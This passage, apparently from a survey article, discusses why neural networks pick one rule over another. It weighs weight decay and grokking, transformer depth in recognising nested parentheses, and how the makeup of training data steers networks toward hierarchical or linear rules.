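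In two further sets of photographs, stronger decay did not improve accuracy on the hardest group of images. Truong and Truong reply that the delay is predictable only if the norm closely tracks which solution the network is using, and that the norm doesn't do this for these photographs. This condition is reasonable, but it would help researchers make predictions only if they checked it before training.

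The assumption that shortcuts have larger norms is also questionable. Truong and Truong justify it by saying that a shortcut puts large weights on a few features, while a structured solution spreads smaller weights over many. But elsewhere in the same paper, they say that training finds shortcuts first because shortcuts have the smaller norm. If that were true, weight decay would help to keep the shortcut.

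### Composing functions or memorising pairs

In modular addition, the alternative to a general rule is memorisation. *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which a network can generalise to new examples without learning the underlying rule. Each input is a row of numbers containing two adjacent letters, called anchors. Each letter stands for an operation: a adds 5, b adds 1, c subtracts 2 and d subtracts 8. The network must apply both operations to the number just before the letters and ignore the other numbers. For the row 23, a, b, 43, 46, the answer is 23 + 5 + 1 = 29.

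The four letters form 16 ordered pairs. Training left out two of them, (c, d) and (d, c), for which the correct operation is to subtract 10. A network could learn the four operations and apply them in turn. It could also learn a separate operation for each of the other 14 pairs, such as "(a, b) means add 6". Both approaches fit the training data and work on new rows with familiar pairs, but only the first gives the right answer for the missing pairs.

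Zhang and colleagues varied weight decay and the size of the initial weights. They drew the initial weights at random with a standard deviation of d^(−γ), where d is the number of inputs to a layer, so a larger γ means smaller weights. For a layer with 100 inputs, γ = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 give standard deviations of about 0.40, 0.10 and 0.025. With decay fixed at 0.01, these three values of γ led to different outcomes:

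- **γ = 0.2:** the network did poorly even on new rows with familiar pairs.
- **γ = 0.5:** it did well on familiar pairs but poorly on the missing ones.
- **γ = 0.8:** it did well on both.

Stronger decay also moved networks towards composing the operations. Ali later reported that a two-layer transformer trained with decay throughout reached 91% accuracy on unseen pairs, scored by the composition rule.

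Zhang and colleagues looked inside the networks by hiding the second letter. A network that works step by step should treat 23 followed by *a* much like 27 followed by *b*, since both give 28 after the first operation. The networks that composed operations treated such inputs similarly, while those that had memorised pairs mostly did not.

These experiments show that training settings can determine which of two solutions a network learns when both fit the training data. They are weaker evidence about weight decay in particular, because the three outcomes above came from changing the initial weights while decay stayed the same. The solutions also differ in more than norm. Zhang and colleagues measured complexity by stable rank, which is low when a weight matrix acts mainly along a few directions, and found it was lowest in the networks that composed. Stable rank differs from norm because halving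 every weight in a matrix halves its norm but leaves its stable rank unchanged.

### Is the norm the cause?

A falling weight norm could be a result of learning the general rule. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) points out that a network that has found a better solution may be able to shrink its weights without losing accuracy. In its experiments, networks held at a constant norm still generalised quickly and reliably. The paper attributes grokking to the size of each update relative to the weights, and a smaller norm increases this ratio.

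Grokking does not require the weight norm to fall. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that grok modular arithmetic without weight decay while their norm is rising, and *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites a similar result from 2023.

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of the same width grokked at similar weight norms, with a spread of about 15% around the average, although they took different lengths of time to get there. This suggested that a network might have to reach a threshold norm before it can generalise.

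Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested that idea in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. They first trained feed-forward networks on modular addition without fixing the weight norm, and recorded the norm at which the networks grokked. They then trained new networks, rescaling the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value. The networks grokked at every norm between 0.85 and 1.15 times the recorded value, so there was no threshold in that range. But grokking took much longer at larger norms, with a 10% increase roughly doubling the time according to the fitted curve. Rescaling the weights only once had little effect.

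This experiment is also evidence that the shrinkage itself may matter little. Decoupled decay multiplies all the weights by the same factor, and rescaling them to a fixed norm cancels this almost exactly. The networks learned the general rule even though decay could not reduce their norm.

This result fits the theory of circuit efficiency better than the idea that training slowly moves a network towards small weights. When the norm is fixed, a network can raise its scores only by using its weights more efficiently, so a fixed norm also favours efficient circuits. The theory also allows the norm to rise, provided the scores rise enough to make the network more efficient overall.

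Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the biggest limitation of their explanation is that grokking also occurs without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent has a similar bias even without weight decay, and that decay strengthens it. This has some mathematical support. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), later work proved that the circular method maximises the margin, the gap between the score of the correct answer and the next highest score. For weights of a given norm, a large margin is much the same as high efficiency.

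Weight decay may still help a network keep a rule it has learned. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a feed-forward network trained without decay eventually generalised, but its norm kept growing and it later stopped generalising. When the network was trained with weight decay of λ = 0.01, its accuracy stayed high. If efficiency is what matters, though, weight decay is only one of several influences that favour it.

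### Small weights and short descriptions

A rule with small weights need not be simple, though people often describe weight decay as a preference for simple rules. An alternative measure is minimum description length, which counts how much information it takes to write down the network and then the data with the network's help. The two measures can give very different results. For example, a weight of 1,000 adds a million to the sum of squares that weight decay penalises, while a weight of 0.3718 adds only 0.14 but takes more information to write down.

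In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) trained small networks to minimise description length. The networks learned several formal languages, including aⁿbⁿ, in which a run of a's is followed by an equally long run of b's. The networks were simple enough that the researchers could prove some of them correct for strings of any length.

*Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) compared this measure with two penalties on weight size, L2, which uses the weights' squares, and L1, which uses their absolute values. It used LSTMs and the same language. According to the summary in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025), the LSTMs failed to learn the correct rule with either penalty, although suitable weights existed. Only description length had the correct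 solution as a minimum, so even a perfect search for the lowest total would have missed it with L1 or L2.

Small weights can make counting inaccurate. At every symbol, an LSTM multiplies its stored count by 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a number between 0 and 1, where z depends on the network's weights. With z = 10, 99.8% of the stored value remains after 50 symbols, but with z = 3, only about 9% does. Exact counting needs a large z, which usually comes from large weights, so penalising large weights tends to make the stored count shrink faster.

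Small weights interfere less with modular addition, because the network only has to give the correct answer the highest score, and shrinking all the scores together doesn't change which is highest. Judging whether parentheses balance is closer to counting. If a head averages +1 and −1 over 40 symbols, a running balance of −1 becomes −0.025, which the network has to distinguish from zero.

Description length, however, is hard to minimise. According to the same 2025 paper, an earlier attempt failed on nested brackets of two kinds because the search did not find a good enough network. Weight decay is much easier to use, even if it measures simplicity less well.

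### When the smallest-norm rule is the wrong one

The rule with the smallest norm may not be the one the researcher wants. The two-weight model learns addition from the example 1 + 1 = 2, which is equally consistent with doubling the first number, but this result depends on how the inputs are scaled. If the second input is always multiplied by ten, the training example becomes (1, 10), and the smallest weights that give 2 are about (0.02, 0.2). The model then answers 5.98 for 2 + 3, because it has nearly learned to double the second number. Weights for correct addition still exist, but their norm is about five times as large.

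The norm of a rule therefore depends on the network and its inputs as well as on the rule. This could explain why the effect of weight decay on the choice between Equal-Count and Nested reversed with depth in the parentheses experiments.

Ungrokking shows the same thing in a real network. On a small enough dataset, memorising is more efficient than generalising, so weight decay favours it even when the network has already learned to add. This is consistent with Varma and colleagues' theory, which says that weight decay favours efficient circuits, whether or not they are the intended ones. The theory also predicts that the efficient circuit will be the intended one when there is enough data.

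A memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the training data grows because it has to store the new examples. This explains why addition beats memorisation, but it gives no reason to expect Nested to beat Equal-Count on parentheses. Both rules give the right answer for every ID string, so neither has to store new examples.

To find out which rule weight decay should favour, researchers could train some networks on strings labelled by Nested and others on strings labelled by Equal-Count, then compare the weight norms they need to reach the same scores. Both training sets should include the strings on which the rules disagree. Repeating this at each depth would give the independent measure of simplicity that Li and colleagues' explanation lacks.

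A further difficulty is that Li and colleagues' runs used little weight decay. A norm ratio of 3 requires a cumulative decay ηλT of about 1.1, more than ten times what their runs at λ = 0.001 could have reached. Yet decay at that strength was enough to make every one-layer network follow Equal-Count. If the decay was decoupled, a long, slow fall in the norm is unlikely to explain this result.

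## The view that depth decides which rule is easy to compute

The weight norm of a rule depends on the network that computes it. On the depth view, the number of layers mainly determines which rules a network can compute easily. One layer can count parentheses but can't easily check their order, a check that a second layer makes easy. This would explain why no one-layer network in the parentheses study learned Nested.

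### Counting takes one layer

Equal-Count needs only the uniform head described earlier, which averages +1 for "(" and −1 for ")". In a string of n parentheses, the end token draws on n + 2 tokens, so it receives

(o(n) − c(n)) / (n + 2).

The feed-forward block needs only two units to compute the distance of this average x from zero, because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The network computes Equal-Count by accepting the string if that distance is small enough.

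When the counts of opening and closing parentheses are unequal, the average is comfortably far from zero. The strings in the parentheses study have even length, so unequal counts differ by at least 2. Even at length 40, the average is therefore at least 2/42, or about 0.048, away from zero.

### Checking every prefix takes two

Nested also requires that the running balance never drops below zero. A second layer can check this as follows:

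1. In the first layer, every position j averages the tokens up to and including its own. The result is the running balance divided by j + 1, because the beginning token counts too.
2. The feed-forward block turns each average x into a flag, max(0, −x), which is positive only where the running balance is negative.
3. In the second layer, the end token averages the flags. The result is zero only if the running balance was never negative.
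4. The last feed-forward block accepts the string if this average is zero and the end token's own average from the first layer is zero as well.

For the string `())(`, the first layer computes these values:

| Token | begin | ( | ) | ) | ( | end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running balance | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| First-layer average | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Flag | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

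A one-layer network can use only the end token's average, which is 0, so it accepts the string. With a second layer, the end token averages the six flags and gets 1/24, which is above zero, so the network rejects the string.

*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformers, includes a two-layer network that recognises well-nested strings. *An Algebra of Transformers* (2026) verifies that this network outputs two numbers that are both zero exactly when the string is well nested. The same weights work for strings of any length.

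In a one-layer network, the end token can't use the running balances at other positions, because all positions compute their averages at the same time. Each value v(j) that the end token averages depends only on the symbol at position j and on j itself. The balance at j is available only after the layer has finished, and there is no later layer to pass it to the end token.

The trained networks fit this account. Li and colleagues looked for heads whose attention from the end token separates positions with a negative running balance from the rest. They found none in the first layer of any network, where a head's input does not yet include the running balances.

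Even a two-layer network has to detect smaller signals for Nested than for Equal-Count. In a string of length 40 whose running balance is negative only once, at position 39, the single flag is 1/40. Averaging over 42 tokens reduces this to 1/1,680, which is 80 times smaller than the smallest signal the network has to detect for Equal-Count. The network could raise every flag to 1 before averaging, but that takes larger weights or layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each token's vector. The small signal may be why so many two-layer networks score about 90% against Nested instead of 100%. If so, their mistakes should mostly be on strings whose balance has few, shallow and late dips below zero.

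### Is Nested impossible with one layer?

In one class of transformers, depth decides which rule is easy to compute. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) studies these networks, which receive no information about position and round most numbers to a fixed precision. The paper describes them with C-RASP, a small programming language whose basic operation, #[…], counts the positions so far where a condition holds.

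In this language Equal-Count is #[(] = #[)]. Nested adds the condition #[ #[(] < #[)] ] = 0, which puts one count inside another and requires that closing parentheses not outnumber opening ones at any position. Yang and colleagues proved that programs with k levels of counting recognise exactly the same sets of strings as k-layer transformers of this kind.

With one level of counting, the answer can depend on how often each symbol occurs and on the last symbol, but not on the order of the others. The strings `(())` and `)(()` have the same counts and the same last symbol, so a one-layer network of this kind must treat them alike and can't compute Nested.

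But this proof doesn't cover the networks in the parentheses study, because they receive information about position. First-Symbol also separates `(())` from `)(()`, and some of the one-layer networks gave First-Symbol's answers on the OOD strings. They could not have done so without position information.

Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, proved a limit that holds even with position information. Imagine that one person holds the symbols at odd positions and another holds those at even positions. The output of a head is a weighted sum of values divided by a sum of weights, and each person can work out their own share of both sums. To find the network's answer, they need to exchange at most

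3m(p + log N)H bits,

where N is the length of the string, H the number of heads, m their width and p the number of bits per number. Yet to recognise well-nested strings with two kinds of bracket, nested at most two deep, the two people need to exchange at least N − 1 bits. A one-layer network for that task must therefore grow roughly in proportion to the length of the strings.

A similar argument works for a single kind of parenthesis. Suppose each person has a list of yes-or-no answers to the same questions, and they want to know whether they both answered yes to any question. In the worst case, this takes about one bit of communication per question. Each person writes "yes" as `)(` and "no" as `()`, and they interleave their symbols, so each question takes up four symbols. They put "(" before the whole string and ")" after it.

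The running balance is 1 at the start of each question. Two yeses give `))((`, which takes the balance down to −1, while any other pair of answers keeps it at 0 or above. The string always has equal counts, so it is well nested only if the two people never both said yes. A one-layer network that computed Nested would solve their problem, so the network must also grow with length.

At length 40, however, this limit rules out almost nothing. A string this long fits only nine questions, so the two people need about nine bits. Heads with a combined width of 64 and 32-bit numbers allow about 7,000. The limit would exclude networks of this size only for strings tens of thousands of symbols long.

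One layer can compute Nested at length 40, at least if we ignore layer normalisation. Suppose the heads give each "(" three times as much attention as each ")", and each position has its own slot in the vectors they average. The amount of attention in slot j then shows which symbol is at position j. The 64 numbers per token leave room for 40 slots. The feed-forward block can add up the slots to get the running balance at each position, and use one unit per position to test whether that balance is negative.

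This one-layer solution would fit in the networks that Li and colleagues trained, so at this length having only one layer makes the rule harder to learn but not impossible to compute. Each position needs its own unit, and the unit for position j has to combine j slots correctly, which takes 820 separate weights for 40 positions. In the two-layer solution, the same few weights check every position, so a violation at any position helps to train them.

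Experiments by Bhattamishra and colleagues support this reading. They trained networks to recognise strings with two kinds of bracket, nested at most two deep. One-layer networks of width 256 were almost perfect up to length 100 but did worse on longer strings, while two-layer networks of width 64 still worked at length 400. So one layer can be enough to learn nesting when the training data require it.

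The training data in the parentheses study never required the networks to learn Nested. The one-layer networks may have failed to learn it as much for that reason as because it is hard to compute. Researchers could test this by training the same networks on data that includes strings such as `())(`, labelled by Nested.

### Each extra layer adds something

Yang and colleagues also proved that adding layers keeps helping beyond two. They consider strings of a's and b's with a fixed number of alternating blocks, such as `aabbba`, which has three. For every k, a network with k + 1 layers can recognise the strings that start with a and have k + 1 blocks, but no network with k layers can.

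The proof treats a string as a path across a grid, with a step to the right for each a and a step up for each b. The innermost comparisons in a counting program are straight lines on this grid. The grid contains a large rectangle that none of the lines cross. Inside it these comparisons never change, so fixed values can replace them, which removes one level of counting. Repeating the step leaves a program with a single level, which ignores order. But the number of blocks still depends on order inside the rectangle, so no such program can exist.

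To test the theory, Yang and colleagues trained networks with one to ten layers to predict which symbols could come next. For this version of the task, k layers should be enough for k + 2 blocks but not for k + 3. With four blocks, one-layer networks got 22% of the strings entirely right and two-layer networks got 100%. With five blocks, accuracy rose from 51% with two layers to 100% with three, and with six blocks, it rose from 37% with three layers to 100% with four. The results matched the theory less well with many blocks. Ten layers should have been enough for twelve blocks, but ten-layer networks got only 62% of those strings right.

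This is the best evidence for the depth view, because the theory predicted in advance where the networks would fail. Extra layers did little harm. For strings with three, four or five blocks, every network with enough layers scored 100%, even those with ten layers.

### Shortcuts that save steps

A natural way to check a string of parentheses is to read it from left to right and update the running balance, which takes 40 steps for 40 symbols. A two-layer transformer reaches the same answer in two steps. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) call such a solution a shortcut because it takes fewer sequential steps than the original procedure. A shortcut in this sense can still follow the correct rule, as the two-layer solution for Nested does.

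The theory concerns finite automata, machines that read one symbol at a time and move between a fixed set of states. Each symbol acts as a function from the current state to the next. Combining these functions in neighbouring pairs, then combining the results in pairs, doubles the number of symbols covered each round. Six rounds cover 64 symbols, so about six layers can replace 40 sequential steps. A number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the input length is always enough.

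Many automata need even less depth, because a fixed number of layers can simulate them on inputs of any length. Liu and colleagues proved this for a large class of automata, including those that count modulo a number. The exceptions are automata whose symbols rearrange the states in sufficiently complicated ways, such as by all the permutations of five objects. If a fixed number of layers could simulate these, it would contradict a widely held conjecture about the power of shallow circuits.

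Liu and colleagues also found that ordinary training can produce shallow solutions, but that these often fail on longer strings or on strings with a different mix of symbols. For example, to decide whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, a shallow network can count the 1s with attention and then use its feed-forward block to tell odd counts from even ones. If the training strings contain between 30 and 70 ones, the block is never trained on a count of 90. The network's overall method is right, but its feed-forward block works only on counts in the training range.

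A network can therefore fail OOD without having learned a different rule. This is less likely in the parentheses study, because its OOD strings have the same range of lengths as the training strings, but it could still happen to networks that compute running balances only roughly.

### Structural grokking and the inverted U

Before the parentheses study, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, had already found that more layers don't always favour the hierarchical rule. They used three tasks:

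- **Brackets:** predicting the next symbol in well-nested strings with 20 kinds of bracket. The test strings had patterns of opening and closing that never occurred in training.
- **Questions:** turning statements into questions by moving an auxiliary, as described earlier.
- **Tense:** changing the tense of a sentence, where the verb can agree with its subject or with the nearest noun.

Murty and colleagues trained networks with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers, using ten seeds at each depth, for 300,000 steps (400,000 on the bracket task). Earlier researchers had stopped training once accuracy on ID sentences levelled off, and had concluded that ordinary transformers fail the two language tasks. With longer training, average OOD accuracy, scored by the hierarchical rule, rose from under 40% to almost 90% on questions and from under 50% to almost 80% on tense. Murty and colleagues named this late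 improvement structural grokking.

On the two language tasks, with ten seeds at each depth, most networks of intermediate depth passed 80% at some point, while the shallowest and deepest networks rarely or never did. Plotted against depth, the success rate forms an inverted U.

Li and colleagues also describe their result as an inverted U, but the two curves peak at different depths. Two layers were best for parentheses but too few for the language tasks, so no number of layers is best in general. A task that needs more computation may move the peak. The parentheses curve also rests on only three depths, so it would have looked like an inverted U whenever the middle depth did best.

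Murty and colleagues then looked for an internal property of the networks that would identify the best depth. They tested weight norm, how narrowly the attention heads focus, and how closely the network's computation on a sentence resembles a tree, in which small phrases combine into larger ones. Weight norm and narrowness of attention increased during training at every depth and didn't distinguish the networks that generalised. The computation was most tree-like at the best depth on both tasks.

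That is a correlation across a few depths, so it is weak evidence about the cause. Every network they examined developed trees close to the real grammar of the sentences, including networks that never learned the hierarchical rule. The weight norm result fits poorly with the view that small weights determine the rule, because these networks moved to the hierarchical rule while their norms were growing.

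### One layer against two on number sequences

*Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) compares transformers of different depths on sequences of numbers modulo 127. Each number depends on the two before it. Under one rule it is their sum, and under another it is twice the previous number plus three times the one before that. In some experiments a tag names the rule before each step, and in others the network has to work it out from the numbers.

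One-layer networks could learn these tasks, but they took far longer to generalise than two-layer networks. The gap appeared when the network had to infer which of three rules applied, when some of the numbers were hidden, and when tags named the rule.

Chen and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the current rule from a network's internal activity. They scored each probe by how well it separated sequences from two rules, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes scored about 0.49 on one-layer networks and on the first layer of two-layer networks, but between 0.996 and 0.999 on the feed-forward block of the second layer.

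This pattern resembles the two-layer solution for Nested. Chen and colleagues proved that two layers are enough to continue such sequences when the network has to infer the rule. In their construction, the first layer tests every candidate rule at each position, and the second combines the recent results, as the second layer of the Nested network combines flags.

But a one-layer network also solved the task. Given six random numbers followed by two that obeyed a rule, it predicted the next number correctly at least 99.5% of the time under either rule. It must have been using information about the rule, even though a linear probe couldn't find it. In this study, a second layer made a rule faster to learn and easier to detect with a linear probe, but it wasn't necessary for following the rule.

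Width could sometimes replace depth. When Chen and colleagues hid up to eight numbers in a row, widening a two-layer network helped, and so did adding layers. When the network also had to infer the rule, a six-layer network succeeded, but a two-layer network four times as wide failed.

The same study shows that networks with the same number of layers can learn different formulas. In a sequence where each number is the sum of the three before it, a number also equals twice the previous number minus the number four places back. This formula needs only two terms, but it can't predict the fourth number, which has no number four places before it. Two-layer networks readily learned this kind of two-term formula when it became usable early in the sequence, but when it became usable only much later, they learned the original three-term rule directly.

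Chen and colleagues also changed the outcome by making an error on the first prediction count 40 times as much. The networks then learned the three-term rule even when a two-term formula was available almost immediately. Two layers could compute either formula throughout, and the structure of the task and the weighting of errors determined which one the networks learned.

### Why might a third layer make Nested less common?

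A three-layer network can compute anything a two-layer network of the same width can. Each layer adds its output to its input, so a layer with zero output weights passes its input through unchanged. What a network can compute therefore doesn't explain why the three-layer networks in the parentheses study learned Equal-Count more often than the two-layer networks did.

It is also puzzling that no two-layer network followed Equal-Count on every OOD string. Equal-Count is part of the calculation for Nested, so it is still easier to compute when two layers are available. If networks simply learned the rule that fits and is easiest to compute, two-layer networks would learn Equal-Count.

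One possible reason is that the extra check is useful early in training. About 81% of length-20 strings with unequal counts have a negative running balance somewhere. A network that checked only for negative balances would accept every positive training string and reject 81% of the length-20 strings with unequal counts, so it would classify about 90% of strings of that length correctly. Learning the check therefore lowers the training loss, although a network that counts perfectly doesn't need it. A network that learns both checks and keeps them ends up with Nested. This would explain why a second layer helps, but not why a third layer makes Equal-Count common again.

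A deeper network can express more functions, so Nested may compete with more alternatives, but that doesn't by itself favour Equal-Count. A network can count in any one of its layers, whereas Nested needs one layer to compute the balances and a later one to check them. A two-layer network therefore has two places to count and one way to arrange Nested, while a three-layer network has three of each. By this rough tally, Nested is relatively more available in the deeper network, which is the opposite of what happened.

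A calculation in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) suggests the opposite. It assumes a learner that draws random weights until it finds a network that fits the training data, and it gives a number of examples that is enough for that network to be accurate on new data from the same source. Each surplus layer increases this number because its weights must not disturb the results of the other layers. The increase is larger for programs with more variables, and Nested needs more variables than Equal-Count, so its disadvantage grows with depth.

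This argument is only suggestive, because the formula gives a sufficient number of examples, not the number a network needs, and random guessing is very different from gradient descent. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' worked example for well-nested strings also requires at least seven layers. By the same reasoning, two-layer networks should lean towards Equal-Count, but they mostly leaned towards Nested.

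A network may fail to learn a rule that it could compute. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a two-layer network that had to infer the rule learned two rules trained together but failed with three. When they added the rules one at a time, a two-layer network learned five. Using twelve layers didn't solve the problem, since the network memorised the training sequences for four rules and stayed near chance on new ones.

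General difficulty in training probably doesn't explain the parentheses results, because all the three-layer networks reached at least 99% on in-distribution strings. The block-counting networks also performed well with more layers than they needed. Three-layer networks may instead learn to count accurately sooner, which would leave little error to train the check for negative balances. Measuring when each ability appears at each depth would test this.

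The one-, two- and three-layer networks have about 53,000, 103,000 and 153,000 weights, so any effect of depth could be an effect of size. Li and colleagues' comparison of two and four heads can't separate the two, because it left the number of weights unchanged. Their LSTMs had about 250,000 weights and never learned Equal-Count, so a large number of weights doesn't always lead to counting, though an LSTM is a very different design. A direct test would compare a two-layer network of width 64 with a three-layer network of width 52, which have almost the same number of weights.

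Three-layer networks might learn Nested if they trained for longer. This is plausible for the networks with intermediate scores. Even those that already followed Equal-Count might change later, because networks in the language tasks favoured the surface rule for a long time before switching. But the deepest networks of Murty and colleagues still did badly after 300,000 steps, so if training time is the explanation, the extra time needed must grow quickly with depth.

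## The view that the training data decide the rule

A three-layer network can compute both Equal-Count and Nested, so its depth doesn't determine which of them it learns. The third view is that the training data determine this. The main evidence for this view comes from experiments that change only the examples and keep the network and its training settings the same.

The training data can influence which of two rules a network learns, even when the rules agree on every training example. A network learns its rule gradually, and one partly learned rule fits some examples better than another does. A network may also learn something from one part of the data and reuse it on the rest.

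### Turning statements into questions

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis) uses the question task described earlier, in which a network can move either the first auxiliary (the linear rule) or the main clause's auxiliary (the hierarchical rule). Both rules turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?", but they give different questions for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move".

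The clause "that do wait" comes at the end of its sentence, which linguists call right-branching. The clause "who doesn't sing" separates the subject from its verb, which they call centre embedding. No training question came from a centre-embedded statement, so both rules fitted all the training questions.

The networks also had to repeat some statements unchanged. This copying task can include centre-embedded statements without revealing how to turn them into questions. Qin and colleagues kept all the question examples and varied only the statements to be copied. They trained six-layer networks with 50 random seeds on each dataset, and every network got all the in-distribution questions right.

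No network learned the hierarchical rule when the copied statements were all right-branching or when there were no copied statements, but the networks strongly favoured it when the statements were all centre-embedded. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference to what a network needs in order to predict the next word of a statement. Nearby words are usually enough to predict a verb's form in a right-branching sentence. In a centre-embedded sentence, the network has to keep track of which noun goes with which verb, and it can then use the same information to find the main auxiliary.

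Networks that had never seen a centre-embedded statement scored about 25% on the OOD questions by the hierarchical rule, which is chance with four auxiliaries, so they followed neither rule. When 1% of the copied statements were centre-embedded, the networks scored 0%, which means they consistently followed the linear rule. A network apparently needs some experience of centre embedding before it applies any rule to such sentences, so the fairest comparison is between datasets that all contain some centre embedding.

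The tense task, where a verb can agree with its subject or with the nearest noun, provides that comparison and needs no copying. Even a centre-embedded sentence can fit both rules, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinets are here", where both nouns are plural. Qin and colleagues trained networks only on sentences that fit both rules and varied the share that were centre-embedded from 5% to 95%, keeping the total number of sentences the same. This share changed which rule the networks learned. At 5%, most scored below chance by the hierarchical rule on right-branching OOD sentences. As the share rose towards 50%, most came to succeed on both right-branching and centre-embedded OOD sentences.

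### Mixed data make the seed matter more

Qin and colleagues also mixed right-branching and centre-embedded statements in different proportions. ID accuracy was stable in every run, but in some runs OOD accuracy kept rising and falling. They measured this instability as the average size of the change in OOD accuracy between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. A run that alternated between 20% and 80% would score 0.6, and one that stayed at either level would score 0.

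Every stable run ended with a score of either 0% or 100% by the hierarchical rule. Mixed data produced more unstable runs, and the stable ones could end with either rule, depending on the seed. Replacing even 1% of the centre-embedded statements with right-branching ones made the hierarchical rule much less likely.

Qin and colleagues argue that the two kinds of statement favour different rules, and that when neither kind dominates, small random differences decide which rule a run learns. They also suggest that structural grokking comes from this competition. On the original mix of statements, every run was at 0% when the training loss levelled off, and some runs moved towards the hierarchical rule only afterwards. Li and colleagues found a similar split among 79 question-forming networks with perfect ID accuracy, which formed a linear cluster and a hierarchical one.

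Chen and colleagues trained a network on a mix of number sequences from two rules and varied how much data it received for each. A small amount of data from one rule could stop the network from generalising on the other, but a larger amount could help it generalise on the other rule when it had too few examples of that rule.

### Diversity and memorisation

A dataset can contain many sentences but few sentence structures. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" have different words but the same syntax tree, the diagram of how words group into phrases. Qin and colleagues measured diversity by the number of distinct trees among the copied statements, which in this experiment were all centre-embedded:

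| Distinct trees | What the networks learned |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable training, but no general rule |
| 5 to 20 | Unstable training |
| 50 or more | Reliably the hierarchical rule |

A network trained on only one tree structure applied the hierarchical rule to sentences with that structure or a similar one, and guessed on the rest. It had memorised how to treat particular structures.

Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 99% right-branching statements, varying the number of trees in the other 1%. The same three stages appeared, except that the most diverse data now led to the linear rule. In these experiments, the diversity of the data determined whether a network learned a general rule, and the share of centre embedding determined which rule it learned.

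Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) proved in *From Shortcut to Induction Head* that, in one simple case, the diversity of the training data determines which rule the model learns. Their one-layer transformer reads ℓ irrelevant tokens, a trigger, an answer, another ℓ irrelevant tokens and the trigger again, and then has to produce the answer. It can find the earlier trigger and copy the token after it, as an induction circuit does. It can also copy the token in the middle of the sequence, because the two irrelevant stretches are equally long. Both methods are always right in training, but only the first works when the stretches differ in length.

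Let q(ℓ) be the share of training sequences with stretches of length ℓ. The result depends on the ratio

R = max q(ℓ)/ℓ ÷ Σ q(ℓ)/ℓ,

where the maximum and the sum run over all the lengths in the data. If R is low enough, the network learns to look for the trigger. If R is too high, it fails on some OOD sequences.

This is because each training sequence strengthens both methods. The positional method needs a separate link for each length, while the link from one trigger to its earlier copy is the same at every length, so evidence for it accumulates. R is the strength of the strongest positional link relative to that accumulated evidence. With a single length, R = 1. With lengths 1 to 10 in equal shares, it is about 0.34, and with lengths 11 to 20, about 0.14. With several triggers, the evidence is divided among them, so R must be lower, roughly in inverse proportion to their number.

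The proof covers a much simplified form of training, in which each of two weight matrices gets one large gradient step. Kawata and colleagues also include each token's predecessor in the input, which a transformer would normally need another layer to compute. Still, the architecture is fixed and there is no weight decay, so only the data can account for the change of method.

### Which parts of the data count towards the error

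The effect of the data also depends on what the network has to predict. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, compared five training objectives:

- **Language modelling:** predict every word of the statement and the question.
- **Prefix language modelling:** read the statement, but count only errors on the question.
- **Sequence-to-sequence:** read the statement with one transformer and write the question with another.
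- **Classification:** choose only the auxiliary that should begin the question.
- **Cloze completion:** fill in the missing auxiliaries in the question.

They tested these on English and German questions, passive sentences, verb tense and a simpler agreement task, leaving out a few combinations that made little sense. Only language modelling consistently led to the hierarchical rule. Models trained this way averaged about 76% OOD accuracy by that rule on English questions and on tense, and more on the other tasks. On English questions, no other objective matched language modelling at any depth from 2 to 16 layers. The closest was prefix language modelling with 12 layers, at 60%.

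This fits the idea that networks learn about syntax from predicting the statements. But the comparison with classification also changes the data, because a network that outputs only an auxiliary can't copy statements, so its training data leave out the centre-embedded ones. Language modelling also isn't always necessary for learning a hierarchical rule, since some of the parentheses networks learned Nested, and they were classifiers.

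Ahuja and colleagues also found both rules inside a single network. They took a partly trained network that scored 30% by the hierarchical rule and removed some of its attention heads. Removing one set of heads left a subnetwork that scored 100%, and removing a different set left one that followed the linear rule and scored 0%. Both subnetworks remained in the full network for the rest of training. When the training data included examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, however, the linear subnetwork disappeared.

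### Comparing grammars

To explain why some data favour the hierarchical rule, Ahuja and colleagues asked which grammar an ideal Bayesian learner would infer from them. Such a learner gives simpler grammars a higher prior probability, and grammars that predict the data better have a higher likelihood. It chooses the grammar with the highest sum of log prior and log likelihood.

They wrote one grammar in which a verb agrees with its subject and another in which it agrees with the nearest noun. For comparison, they included a grammar that lists every sentence pattern separately and one that lets any type of word follow any other. They scored all four on 120 sentence patterns and on 12, using only patterns that fit both agreement rules:

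| Grammar | Simplicity, 120 patterns | Fit, 120 patterns | Total, 120 patterns | Total, 12 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | **−1,006** | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
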